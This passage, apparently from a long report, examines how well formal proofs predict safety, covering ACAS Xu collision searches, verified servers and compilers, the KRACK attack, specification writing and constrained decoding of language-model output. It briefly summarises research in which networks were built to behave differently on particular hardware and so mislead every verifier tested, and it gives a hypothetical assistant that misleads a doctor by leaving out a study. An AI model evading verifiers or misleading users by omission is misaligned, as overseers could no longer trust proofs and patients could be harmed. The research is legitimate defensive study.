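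Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed all advice exactly and at once, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. These assumptions make the system's task easier than it would be in real flight, so a failure under them is serious, but a proof of safety would cover only part of what a real drone might meet.

The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches a drone from behind. The drone, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commands a right turn. The drone keeps turning until the aircraft are about 250 feet apart. Based on the published starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the drone had flown straight.

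In another case, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to get clear in time. A third encounter, lasting 159 seconds, probably goes wrong because the networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, which jumps from one end of the scale to the other when the intruder crosses directly behind the drone. At that moment the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and the collision follows soon afterwards.

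Checking for a turn when the intruder is straight ahead would not have exposed most of these failures. In three of the four encounters that Bak and Tran describe, the intruder never comes within 45 degrees of straight ahead, so the property never applies. The usual measure of success might not have exposed them either. Developers often compare the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

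### Where the proof held and what simulation found

Bak and Tran proved the quantised system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour). The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The system was unsafe just below that range, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. It is meant to work at any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, but few drones fly at the proved speeds, so the share of real use that the proof covers, c in the earlier risk formula, would be close to zero.

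The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the real system, which usually reduces performance slightly, and Bak and Tran suggest that this might make certification easier.

Even a closed-loop proof can mislead if it covers too few conditions. Earlier researchers had proved a simpler system related to ACAS Xu safe with the drone flying at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Bak and Tran proved the quantised system with the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute, but found the collisions when they let the speeds vary.

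For comparison, they ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with random starting positions and speeds. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. A hundred batches of each kind still missed whole ranges of speed in which the backward search found collisions. The speeds below are in feet per second.

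| Method | Slowest intruder in a collision, same altitude | Fastest drone in a collision, same altitude | Fastest drone in a collision, different starting altitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 927.6 | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Backward search | 390.1 | 881.6 | 964.1 |

These results do not give an accident rate, because the speeds and positions of real aircraft are not chosen at random. For example, an encounter between a very slow drone and an intruder flying close to the speed of sound may be extremely rare.

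Critics of checkable properties can point out that most of the work on these networks went into open-loop properties that do not rule out the collisions. Defenders can reply that a formal method found the fault, in a benchmark that existed because researchers had begun with properties they could check. The case also supports the engineers who want to start from the hazard, since Bak and Tran found the fault by checking for collisions.

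Bak and Tran did not compare networks that command a turn when the intruder is straight ahead with networks that do not, so their study doesn't show that the two groups collide equally often. Researchers could make this comparison fairly easily by training a few hundred networks to imitate the same table, checking the property on each, and counting the collisions in each group.

### Deriving the network's property from the hazard

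More recent work shows that an open-loop property can rule out a collision if someone derives it from the hazard. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, explain their method with a car that follows another car. They first prove that the follower never crashes, however long the trip lasts, as long as it sticks to certain permitted actions. Full braking is always permitted, while other actions are permitted only when the distance and speed satisfy certain conditions. The network f then has to satisfy

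Inv(x) ⇒ Allowed(x, f(x)) for every state x,

where Inv(x) means that x is one of the states in which the safety proof applies, and Allowed means that the chosen action is permitted there. This property concerns one input and one output, so ordinary verifiers can help to check it. A theorem then guarantees that a car controlled by any network with the property never crashes in the model. In the language of safety cases, the researchers have proved the linking claim, although a real car still has to behave like the model.

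The researchers applied the method to a related set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, leaving out the advice "clear of conflict". For an intruder in level flight, the networks' advice was safe when the previous advice had been "do not climb" or "do not descend". For the other six kinds of previous advice, the tool found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the advice changes from climbing to descending, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, the researchers found failures even in the two cases that had been safe.

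The method therefore requires a proof that certain actions are safe, and it depends on the network being small. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units. Their results still weaken one simple form of the critics' complaint, that an open-loop property is a poor predictor merely because it concerns a single answer. The property about turning is weak because nobody derived it from a proof that collisions cannot happen.

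*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a different approach, which keeps part of the original lookup table. The system looks for a stored table entry for each input and runs the network only if there is none. In an earlier study of this design, the two best networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time, and the stored entries took up less than 0.2 megabytes, compared with more than 100 for the networks. Agreeing with the table prevents collisions only if following the table's advice would prevent them. Teuber and colleagues note that other researchers had shown that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe.

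### Small changes and natural changes

The jump in the intruder's direction also shows a weakness of local robustness. When the intruder crosses the line behind the drone, its direction changes by a fraction of a degree, but the number representing that direction changes by almost 360. A proof of local robustness at 179.9 degrees would cover 179.8 but not −179.9, although the three directions are nearly the same.

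Mangal and colleagues think that a photograph classifier that withstands tiny changes to pixels can also cope better with rain, dusk or a tilted camera. They cite findings that robustness to small changes can improve robustness to other alterations and to images unlike the training data. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, however, the best defence against small changes failed on every image when only the background was different. Both results may be right, because the benefit could extend to some kinds of change and not to others. Gilmer and colleagues also altered their images deliberately, so their test shows that the benefit has limits but is weak evidence about the effects of weather.

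A developer can test a particular product's classifier on photographs taken in rain. The results would be better evidence of how it performs in rain than the proof of local robustness. The proof would be most useful for conditions that the developer cannot photograph, but the developer also cannot check whether it correctly predicts the classifier's performance in those conditions.

The claim that a more robust classifier can make a whole system provably safer has even less direct support. Mangal and colleagues infer it partly from the finding that some classifiers were more accurate on the images where they were locally robust. But that finding compares different images for the same classifier. Some images may be both easier to label correctly and further from the boundary between two labels, in which case making the classifier more robust would not make it more accurate. A direct test would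 calculate the whole system's safety guarantee with classifiers that are equally accurate but differ in robustness.

### Bugs around verified servers

Verified software offers better evidence, because outsiders have searched whole programs for faults after the proofs were complete. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The developers had proved that their code followed the protocol. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing the code and found 16 bugs.

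| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not forbid the server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | After a crash in one component, IronFleet's tools reported that any program was correct |
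| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer could make a server crash or hang. Several came from false assumptions about the outside world, for example that the network delivers each message exactly once. One crash occurred in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified program. The proof did not cover memory use, and the server ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

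The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it did not require the server to discard repeated requests. The server did discard them, as users would expect, but Fonseca and colleagues switched this off by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they defined correctness differently. For the hospital's assistant, a repeated request could mean two doses of morphine from two copies of the same valid order.

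The proofs seem to have protected the protocols. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the total number of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger, have many more features and users, and were searched for bugs in a different way.

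Those 12 bugs were about 2% of the 555 in the sample. Another 230 were in the code that stores data on a single machine, and 160 were in management tools. Some bugs do more harm than others, and a protocol bug that corrupts every copy of the data may be much worse than a faulty menu, so perfect protocols could remove more than 2% of the harm. Even so, a protocol can be proved correct while most of the system's bugs remain.

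Once the researchers knew where to look, they built a set of tests, aimed mainly at the boundary between verified and unverified code, that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer. This fits the idea that proving more of a system helps, but IronFleet is only one system.

### Testing a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into processor instructions. If the compiler makes a mistake, a correct program may do the wrong thing. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. The proof assumes that the original program avoids operations that the C standard leaves undefined.

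In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

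Six of the CompCert bugs that produced wrong results were in the front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not cover. Two others came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions that do not exist, and the next program in the chain rejected them. Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's optimisation stages, where all the other compilers had some.

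CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. In early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the researchers could no longer find a program that the latest version translated incorrectly. However, Csmith did not generate strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the tests provide little evidence of how CompCert handles those.

Researchers later found more faults. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions one rarely used instruction that CompCert wrote out in the wrong order and two whose formal descriptions omitted the fact that they overwrite certain stored values. John Regehr, who helped develop Csmith, points out that confidence in CompCert depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022),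 Monniaux and Boulmé examine everything else that the proof takes on trust, including the proof checker, in which people had found about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger such a bug in a way that hid a wrong translation.

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes the use of CompCert in software that controls safety functions in nuclear plants. The developers avoid the extensions that the proof does not cover, and they cite independent tests in which CompCert had orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. This is good evidence that a faulty translation is unlikely to cause an accident, but CompCert will preserve any error already in the source code, such as the wrong temperature for shutting down a reactor.

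Verifiers for neural networks leave a similar gap between the proof and the running program. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Under one common format and rounding rule, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular hardware or software. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Since the researchers designed the networks to do this, the experiment shows that an attacker could exploit the gap, but not how often an ordinary network violates a proved property.

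### A secret key used twice

The proofs about Wi-Fi were sound and covered an important property, but attackers could still cause the harm. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. Other researchers had proved that this key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity.

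KRACK leaves both properties intact. The attacker blocks the device's last message, so the access point sends the third message again. On receiving it, a vulnerable device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter that numbers its packets. The key and the counter together determine a string of bits, K, which the device combines with each packet to encrypt it. After the reset, the device uses the same string for two different packets, P₁ and P₂. An attacker who records both can calculate

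(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The unknown K has disappeared. If the attacker can guess the contents of one packet, the other is readable.

The hazard was that a stranger could read private traffic. A secret key prevents this only if the device never uses the same key and counter twice. In Assurance 2.0, that condition would be a side-claim, and someone would have had to ask whether it was true. The proofs did not cover key installation, so they could not show whether the condition held. Manufacturers fixed the problem by preventing devices from installing the same key again, which is also a precise property that a tool could check.

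### Evidence that could settle the matter

In the software cases, proofs were good predictors of the absence of the faults they directly addressed. Long searches found no protocol bugs in the verified servers and no optimisation errors in CompCert. Proofs were much less reliable predictors for the whole system, because the remaining faults lay in unverified code, incomplete models and unstated conditions. A proof therefore best predicts freedom from a hazard when the fault it rules out is nearly the same as the hazard. Wrong translation by a compiler is close to the hazard itself, while a turn command is much further from a collision because so much can happen in between.

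The cases are imperfect evidence because they measure only bugs, simulated encounters and a demonstrated attack, not harm to people. They are also not a random sample. KRACK became famous partly because the proofs had missed it, and a proved protocol that nobody manages to break gets less attention, so the cases make proofs look worse than they are. But teams that attempt a formal proof may be unusually careful, and that care, rather than the proofs, may explain some of the success of the clean protocols and compiler.

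Accident statistics will rarely settle the question, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose researchers wanted to confirm the earlier estimate that a format check lowers a ward's yearly risk of a tenfold overdose from 0.001 to 0.00098. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need to observe about 39 million wards with the check and as many without it, each for a year. Even if the check halved the risk, they would need about 47,000 wards in each group.

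Software vulnerabilities are common enough to count. The 123 open-source libraries in Anthropic's 2026 project would allow a useful comparison, because outsiders regularly report bugs in such code. Researchers could match each library with a similar one that has no proof and count the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders report in both over the next few years. They would have to keep a separate record of the bugs that Claude found while writing the proofs, since fixing those would make a library safer even if the finished proof added nothing. They should also count faults of types the proofs do not cover. If memory errors fell but total vulnerabilities did not, attackers and bug hunters would probably have moved to other weaknesses.

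## Whether the properties that matter can be stated precisely

Proofs predict safety best when the property proved is nearly the same as the hazard, but developers can use such a property only if someone can state the hazard precisely. If nobody can define what it means to overlook a pedestrian or mislead a doctor, developers have to prove something else, but if someone can, proving something else is only a habit, which they could drop. Researchers have tried several ways of specifying what a system should do, and the results vary widely between kinds of hazard.

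### A definition that would do the network's job

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of a network that must slow a car down whenever a stop sign comes into view. To state this as a rule about pixels, an engineer would have to describe every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. An engineer who could write that description could turn it into a program and would not need machine learning.

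Suppose D is a complete definition of a pedestrian that a computer can evaluate, so that D(x) is true exactly when image x shows a pedestrian. Anyone who ran D on the camera images would have a perfect pedestrian detector. A proof that a network agrees with D on every image would be useful only if D were too slow for a moving car. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because engineers use machine learning when they cannot write a definition and then need the definition to verify the result. The hospital assistant has the same problem, because a program that could work out which dose a doctor meant from any typed request would already do the hardest part of the assistant's job.

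The argument does not apply to every property. Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check, such as drawing up a school timetable without clashes. Recognition is different because it has only a few possible answers, so a program could try each one and keep the one the definition accepts.

The argument also concerns complete definitions in terms of the raw input. A rule that a car must stay two metres away from every person refers to positions, not pixels. A simulator sets those positions itself, so software can check the rule there without recognising anyone. On a real road, the car has to find the people with its sensors, and there is still no complete definition of how the camera image determines their positions.

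### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues propose to fill the gap with another network. They train a network g only to recognise stop signs and then ask a verifier to prove a rule about g and the driving network f:

g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x.

They extended the verifier Marabou to handle such rules. They then tried a simpler version on road signs and handwritten digits, in which f must name the sign or digit that g has recognised. All the road-sign networks satisfied the rule. For the digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case it could settle. The road-sign networks had only 36 hidden units and took images of 16 by 16 pixels, and the researchers suspect that the low resolution helped these networks pass.

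If the rule holds, f can fail to brake only for stop signs that g misses, so if g misses 1% of a set of stop signs, f misses at most 1% of them. But a manufacturer could get this guarantee without any proof by installing g in the car and braking whenever it detects a sign. The proof is more useful if g cannot run in the car, perhaps because it is too slow, but then g may also be too large for the verifier. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could supply reference networks, which would give every manufacturer the same definition to meet.

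Anyone relying on the proof then has to trust g. If neither network has learned to recognise signs covered in snow, both will miss them and the proof will still succeed. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different design, to make shared mistakes less likely. A g that never output "yes" would make the rule trivially true, so a reviewer also needs evidence of g's accuracy, which has to come from testing.

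### Patterns inside the network

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, looked for a definition inside the network they wanted to verify. Each hidden unit in such a network is either on, with a positive output, or off. Their method for the digit 1 had three steps:

1. Run every training image of a 1 through the network and record which units are on.
2. Keep the units that are on for at least 99% of these images and those that are off for at least 99%. This list is the activation pattern.
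3. Ask a verifier to prove that the network answers "1" for every possible input that matches the pattern.

The proof succeeded for a network with four layers of 256 units. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, so the proof covered 84% of them. The usual method, which proves local robustness around each training image, covered 0%. The largest tolerance in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05 per pixel, and any two images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel.

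The digit 1 gave the best result. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images matched their digit's pattern. The results also depend on the 99% threshold. When the researchers kept only units that behaved the same way for every training image, the pattern for 1 matched 99% of the 1s, but it also matched eight images of other digits and no longer guaranteed the answer "1".

The main worry is that the specification comes from the network being tested. If the network had learned to recognise 1s by a smudge that happened to be in the training images, the pattern would include the units that respond to the smudge, and the proof could still succeed. Checking whether an image matches the pattern also requires running the network, which already gives its answer, and the proof does not show whether that answer is correct.

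The test images provide better evidence of that. Across all ten digits, 7,815 of the 10,000 images matched the pattern for their own digit, and there were only 24 matches with a wrong digit's pattern. A developer could reasonably use the patterns to flag unusual images for a person to check. But the evidence for that use would come from ordinary testing, and the proof would contribute little.

In their 2024 follow-up, Geng and colleagues removed units that the proof did not need, which makes a pattern match more inputs. They tried this on one of the ACAS Xu networks, in the region where it advises a weak left turn. Neighbourhoods around three example points covered 4.23% of the region, and the reduced pattern covered 32.43%. Much of the gain came from drawing on data from the whole region, since a pattern based on the same three points covered 10.61%.

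### Rules taken from older systems and from data

When a neural network replaces an older program that people already trust, the older program's behavior can be a source of rules for the network. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, wrote rules this way for Pensieve, a network that chooses the bit rate, and so the picture quality, of streaming video. They recorded what two older algorithms did in thousands of situations, looked for ranges of conditions in which neither algorithm ever chose certain bit rates, and generated 30 rules from them. One rule requires one of the two lowest bit rates when the player has only four to five seconds of video in reserve after three slow downloads.

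None of the three versions of Pensieve satisfied all the rules, and the largest broke 28 of them. In one counterexample, it chose the highest bit rate with four seconds of video left after a slow download, which could make the video stall. Rules that experts wrote for the 2023 verification competition covered none of the situations recorded from the older algorithms, so the generated rules were at least closer to normal use.

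A network may also break such a rule because its choice is better than that of the older algorithms. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore treat the rules as guidance rather than strict requirements. The rules are also approximate, since one of the two older algorithms broke them in 13% of the situations the rules covered.

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates rules from labelled data, without an older system. A decision tree splits the data into groups with similar answers, and each group becomes a rule that the output must lie within a certain range when the inputs lie within certain ranges. The generated rules beat human-written ones by up to 53% on a score that combines how often the rules are right with how much of the data they cover.

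Jin and colleagues' guarantee of each rule's accuracy is easy to misread because it counts every case outside the rule's ranges as correct. A rule that applies to 1% of the data and is wrong half of the time would count as 99.5% accurate. They used only simple ranges, partly because verifiers handle these efficiently, so the tools influenced the specification here as well.

The hospital could derive rules from orders its pharmacists approved in past years. The rules might catch an order for 50 milligrams of morphine if similar patients usually received 5. But they would also preserve any mistake the pharmacists made regularly, and they would reject some correct orders for unusual patients.

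### Specifications drafted by language models

Language models can draft formal specifications from plain text, but a draft can be precise and still wrong. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a program that should return the elements two lists share. A model's specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it strong, even though a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

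How often drafts match the intent depends heavily on the task. According to *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the makers of a 2025 benchmark for writing proved programs went through its specifications themselves. They judged roughly 10% to be too weak, and about another sixth to be bad translations of the task.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 programming contest problems. They turned each specification into a program and ran it on test cases, including some that contestants wrote to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. The figure was 51.1% to 57.8% for other leading models and 21.5% to 25.5% for open-source models. The tests can miss errors, so the true shares of correct specifications may be lower. For shorter statements about code,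 *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports success rates of 89.7% and 75.7% with two open models.

The results were much worse when models were also given a faulty program. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program without indicating whether the program was correct. For the 903 faulty programs, about a quarter of the specifications matched the requirement. Depending on the model, about 4% to 9% of the faulty programs passed verification against the model's specification, usually because the model had copied the bug into the specification and otherwise because the specification was too weak to expose it.

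A quarter probably underestimates what models can do. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and counted a specification as a failure if they could not classify it. For GPT-5.5, they could not classify the specifications for 303 of the 903 programs.

Models can also help check specifications. In Amster and colleagues' method, one model translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares that translation with the original requirement. Averaged over faithful and defective specifications, the method's accuracy was 88% to 93%, depending on the formal language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw the requirement and specification together. The test included 182 deliberately defective examples that a verifier had accepted.

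Lahiri argues that only users can decide whether a specification is right, and that software should help by asking them about concrete examples. In a study of 15 professional developers, answering such questions raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. A hospital's pharmacists could answer similar questions about sample orders without learning a formal language.

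All these tasks began with a description of what the program should do. Models could therefore help the hospital formalise a rule that its pharmacists can already put into words, such as a lower morphine limit for patients with weak kidneys. If people disagree about what a word like "misleading" means, a model can propose a definition, but a verifier cannot show that the definition is right.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

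Several papers from 2026 prove that no general method can verify the safety or alignment of every AI system. Each theorem concerns checking a property that someone has already stated, so these results don't settle whether the important properties can be stated.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem (1953), assuming a system that can carry out any computation and an unlimited range of inputs. Under these assumptions, no single procedure can decide for every such system whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all of them have it or none do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a related theorem that checking an alignment property of a feed-forward network over all inputs is NP-hard, which means it may be very slow but is not impossible. Neither theorem prevents an engineer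 from proving a property of one particular program, as the developers of CompCert did.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether a program may run. The gatekeeper cannot approve every program that never performs a forbidden action while rejecting all the others. This theorem assumes that programs can perform any computation, that they may run forever, and that a machine must be able to check the evidence for each decision in finite time. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. To approve this program, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle points out that the rule against ever performing a forbidden action can be stated briefly and exactly,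 and that a time limit makes it checkable, though checking it may require running the program for nearly that long.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, assumes a policy already written formally and a proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. The complexity of a case is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan shows that, for any large enough n, the system cannot prove that a case both complies with the policy and has a complexity above n.

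Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity. This does not follow if certifying a case means proving only that it complies. If a hospital's policy is that a dose must not exceed 10 milligrams, a simple program can confirm this for every compliant order, however complicated the rest of the order is. The theorem rules out proofs about the complexity of a case, and the hospital does not need those to check compliance.

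### Hazards by how well people can state them

The table sorts some hazards into three groups, a judgement based on the examples so far rather than on a survey.

| Group | Hazard | Precise statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated well | Two aircraft nearly collide | They are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart | Whether the sensors report the right positions |
| Stated well | A program corrupts its memory | It writes to an address outside the space set aside | Whether the model of the processor is right |
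| Stated well | A stranger reads a patient's record | A user opens a record without permission for it | Whether the list of permissions is right |
| Stated through a stand-in | A car overlooks a pedestrian | A second network detects a person and the first does not | People whom both networks miss |
| Stated through a stand-in | A patient receives a harmful dose | The dose exceeds a limit based on weight and kidney function | Harmful doses below the limit |
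| No agreed statement | An answer misleads its reader | None | |
| No agreed statement | A system manipulates its user | None | |

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's assistant whether a painkiller is safe for patients with kidney disease. The assistant describes two reassuring studies and leaves out a third that found serious harm. The answer is misleading even though every sentence in it is true. A rule against causing false beliefs would require a model of what the doctor already knows and will infer. A rule requiring answers to include every relevant study would need a definition of "relevant", and an answer that listed 200 studies could still hide the important one.

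Manipulation is also hard to define precisely. A rule against influencing people through their emotions would forbid a frightening but accurate warning about an overdose. A rule against influence that people would reject if they understood it depends on what each person would think in a situation that never arises.

Whether developers can justify proving a substitute property therefore depends on the hazard. Unauthorised access to records can be stated precisely, so a supplier cannot use imprecision as an excuse for proving only that the assistant's output has a valid format. For harmful doses, the supplier can state a useful limit but has to explain what it misses. For misleading answers, the supplier can at present only prove some other property, so the safety case also needs other evidence, such as doctors' reviews of real answers.

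### A test with independent teams

Researchers could find out how large each group is by taking 50 hazards from real hazard analyses. For each hazard, several experts would separately judge a few hundred cases, half of them chosen to look dangerous. Independent teams would write formal statements of the hazard without seeing these judgements, and other teams would search for cases where a statement gives the wrong result. The statements could not rely on a trained network, because the experts would then be testing another detector.

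If the experts agreed with each other on 95% of the cases and the best statement agreed with them almost as often, the hazard could be stated precisely, and developers who left it out of a proof would be doing so by choice. If the experts agreed that often but the best statement matched them on only 70% of the cases, they would share an idea of the hazard that nobody had yet formalised. Developers would then need a stand-in, and it would be worth repeating the test as language models get better at drafting specifications. If the experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the cases, little more than they would by guessing, they would first have to settle what they mean by the hazard.

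## What checkable properties establish about language models

Nobody can yet define precisely what it means for a language model to mislead a doctor. But developers can guarantee that a model's output has a certain format, block some of its actions, and measure its score on a test. Arguments that a language model is safe rely mostly on such evidence, some of which relates much more directly to the harm than the rest.

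### How software forces a valid format

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, a number or a bracket. At each step, the model gives every token it knows a probability, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the choice:

1. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines valid output. Software can generate one from a JSON schema.
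2. Before each token, a program works out which tokens are legal, meaning that some valid output could continue with them.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The software picks one of the legal tokens, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write steps 3 and 4 as a formula equivalent to

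q(z | h) = π(z | h) / α(h) if z is legal, and 0 otherwise.

Here h is the request plus the text so far, π(z | h) is the model's own probability for the token z, and α(h) is the total probability of the legal tokens.

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's assistant to order 5 milligrams of morphine. In the dose field, the grammar accepts only a number. The model gives "5" a probability of 60%, "50" 10% and the word "five" 30%. The program removes "five", so α is 0.7, and the probabilities of "5" and "50" rise to about 86% and 14%. The program checks tokens only against the grammar, not against the doctor's request, so it would also accept an order for 50 milligrams.

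In this example, the filter even makes the overdose more likely. Without it, 30% of the orders would contain the word "five", and the hospital's software would reject them, so the doctor would have to try again. With the filter, most of these orders become correct, but about 4 in every 100 orders change from a harmless rejection into a tenfold overdose.

### Valid output with wrong values

Real models also produce well-formed output with wrong contents. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with the right one. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, satisfied the schema 99% of the time, but only 80% of its values were right. The best result of any model was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on transcripts of meetings. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted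 as wrong if the expected value was "American". The researchers also turned the models' reasoning off or as low as it would go, and newer models may do better.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found errors very similar to the tenfold dose error. A small model had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. When a grammar enforced the same format, every entry was still valid, but only 48% were correct. Almost all the errors were wrong durations. In one case, the model turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a valid entry for 180 minutes.

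Ray also tested three small models on simple puzzles. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of answers that were valid but wrong also rose, from 49.5% to 88.9%. These models have fewer than two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are far weaker than any model a hospital is likely to buy.

### The dispute over format and accuracy

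Researchers disagree about what causes such losses. Reddy and colleagues attribute them to the filter. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, describing the format in the prompt lowered their six models' accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and enforcing it reduced accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. They explain that the filter makes a model begin with a bracket when it would otherwise begin with a sentence. Each forced token moves the model further from what it would normally write, which can distort its choice of answer.

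*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its tests of six models with public weights, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a grammar lowered them by only 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format, although one of them lost 59 points on mathematics when a grammar enforced XML. The effect may vary from model to model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered one model's score by 1.2 points and another's by 25.3.

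Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions enforcement cannot lower accuracy at all. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The filter divides each of these by an α that is at most 1, so for a correct answer Y\* with T tokens,

P(Y\* with the filter) = P(Y\*) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T) ≥ P(Y\*).

The proof assumes that the correct answer is legal and that the model has the same prompt and reasoning with and without the filter. It also assumes that a correct answer in an unusable format counts as wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues matched these conditions in experiments, accuracy was generally as high or higher with enforcement than without it.

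These findings are compatible because a model can work through a problem before writing JSON when no schema is enforced, but a schema with room only for the answer prevents this. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and write only the answer as JSON. It wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When allowed to write a free draft first, it correctly answered 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating reasoning from formatting.

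Better reasoning doesn't remove the proof's limitation for a safety case, which is that dividing by the α values also raises the probability of every wrong answer that is legal, as it did for 50 milligrams. Accuracy can improve because fewer outputs are unusable, but an unusable order is much less dangerous than a usable wrong one. A hospital can find out whether enforcement creates new errors by counting wrong doses with and without it.

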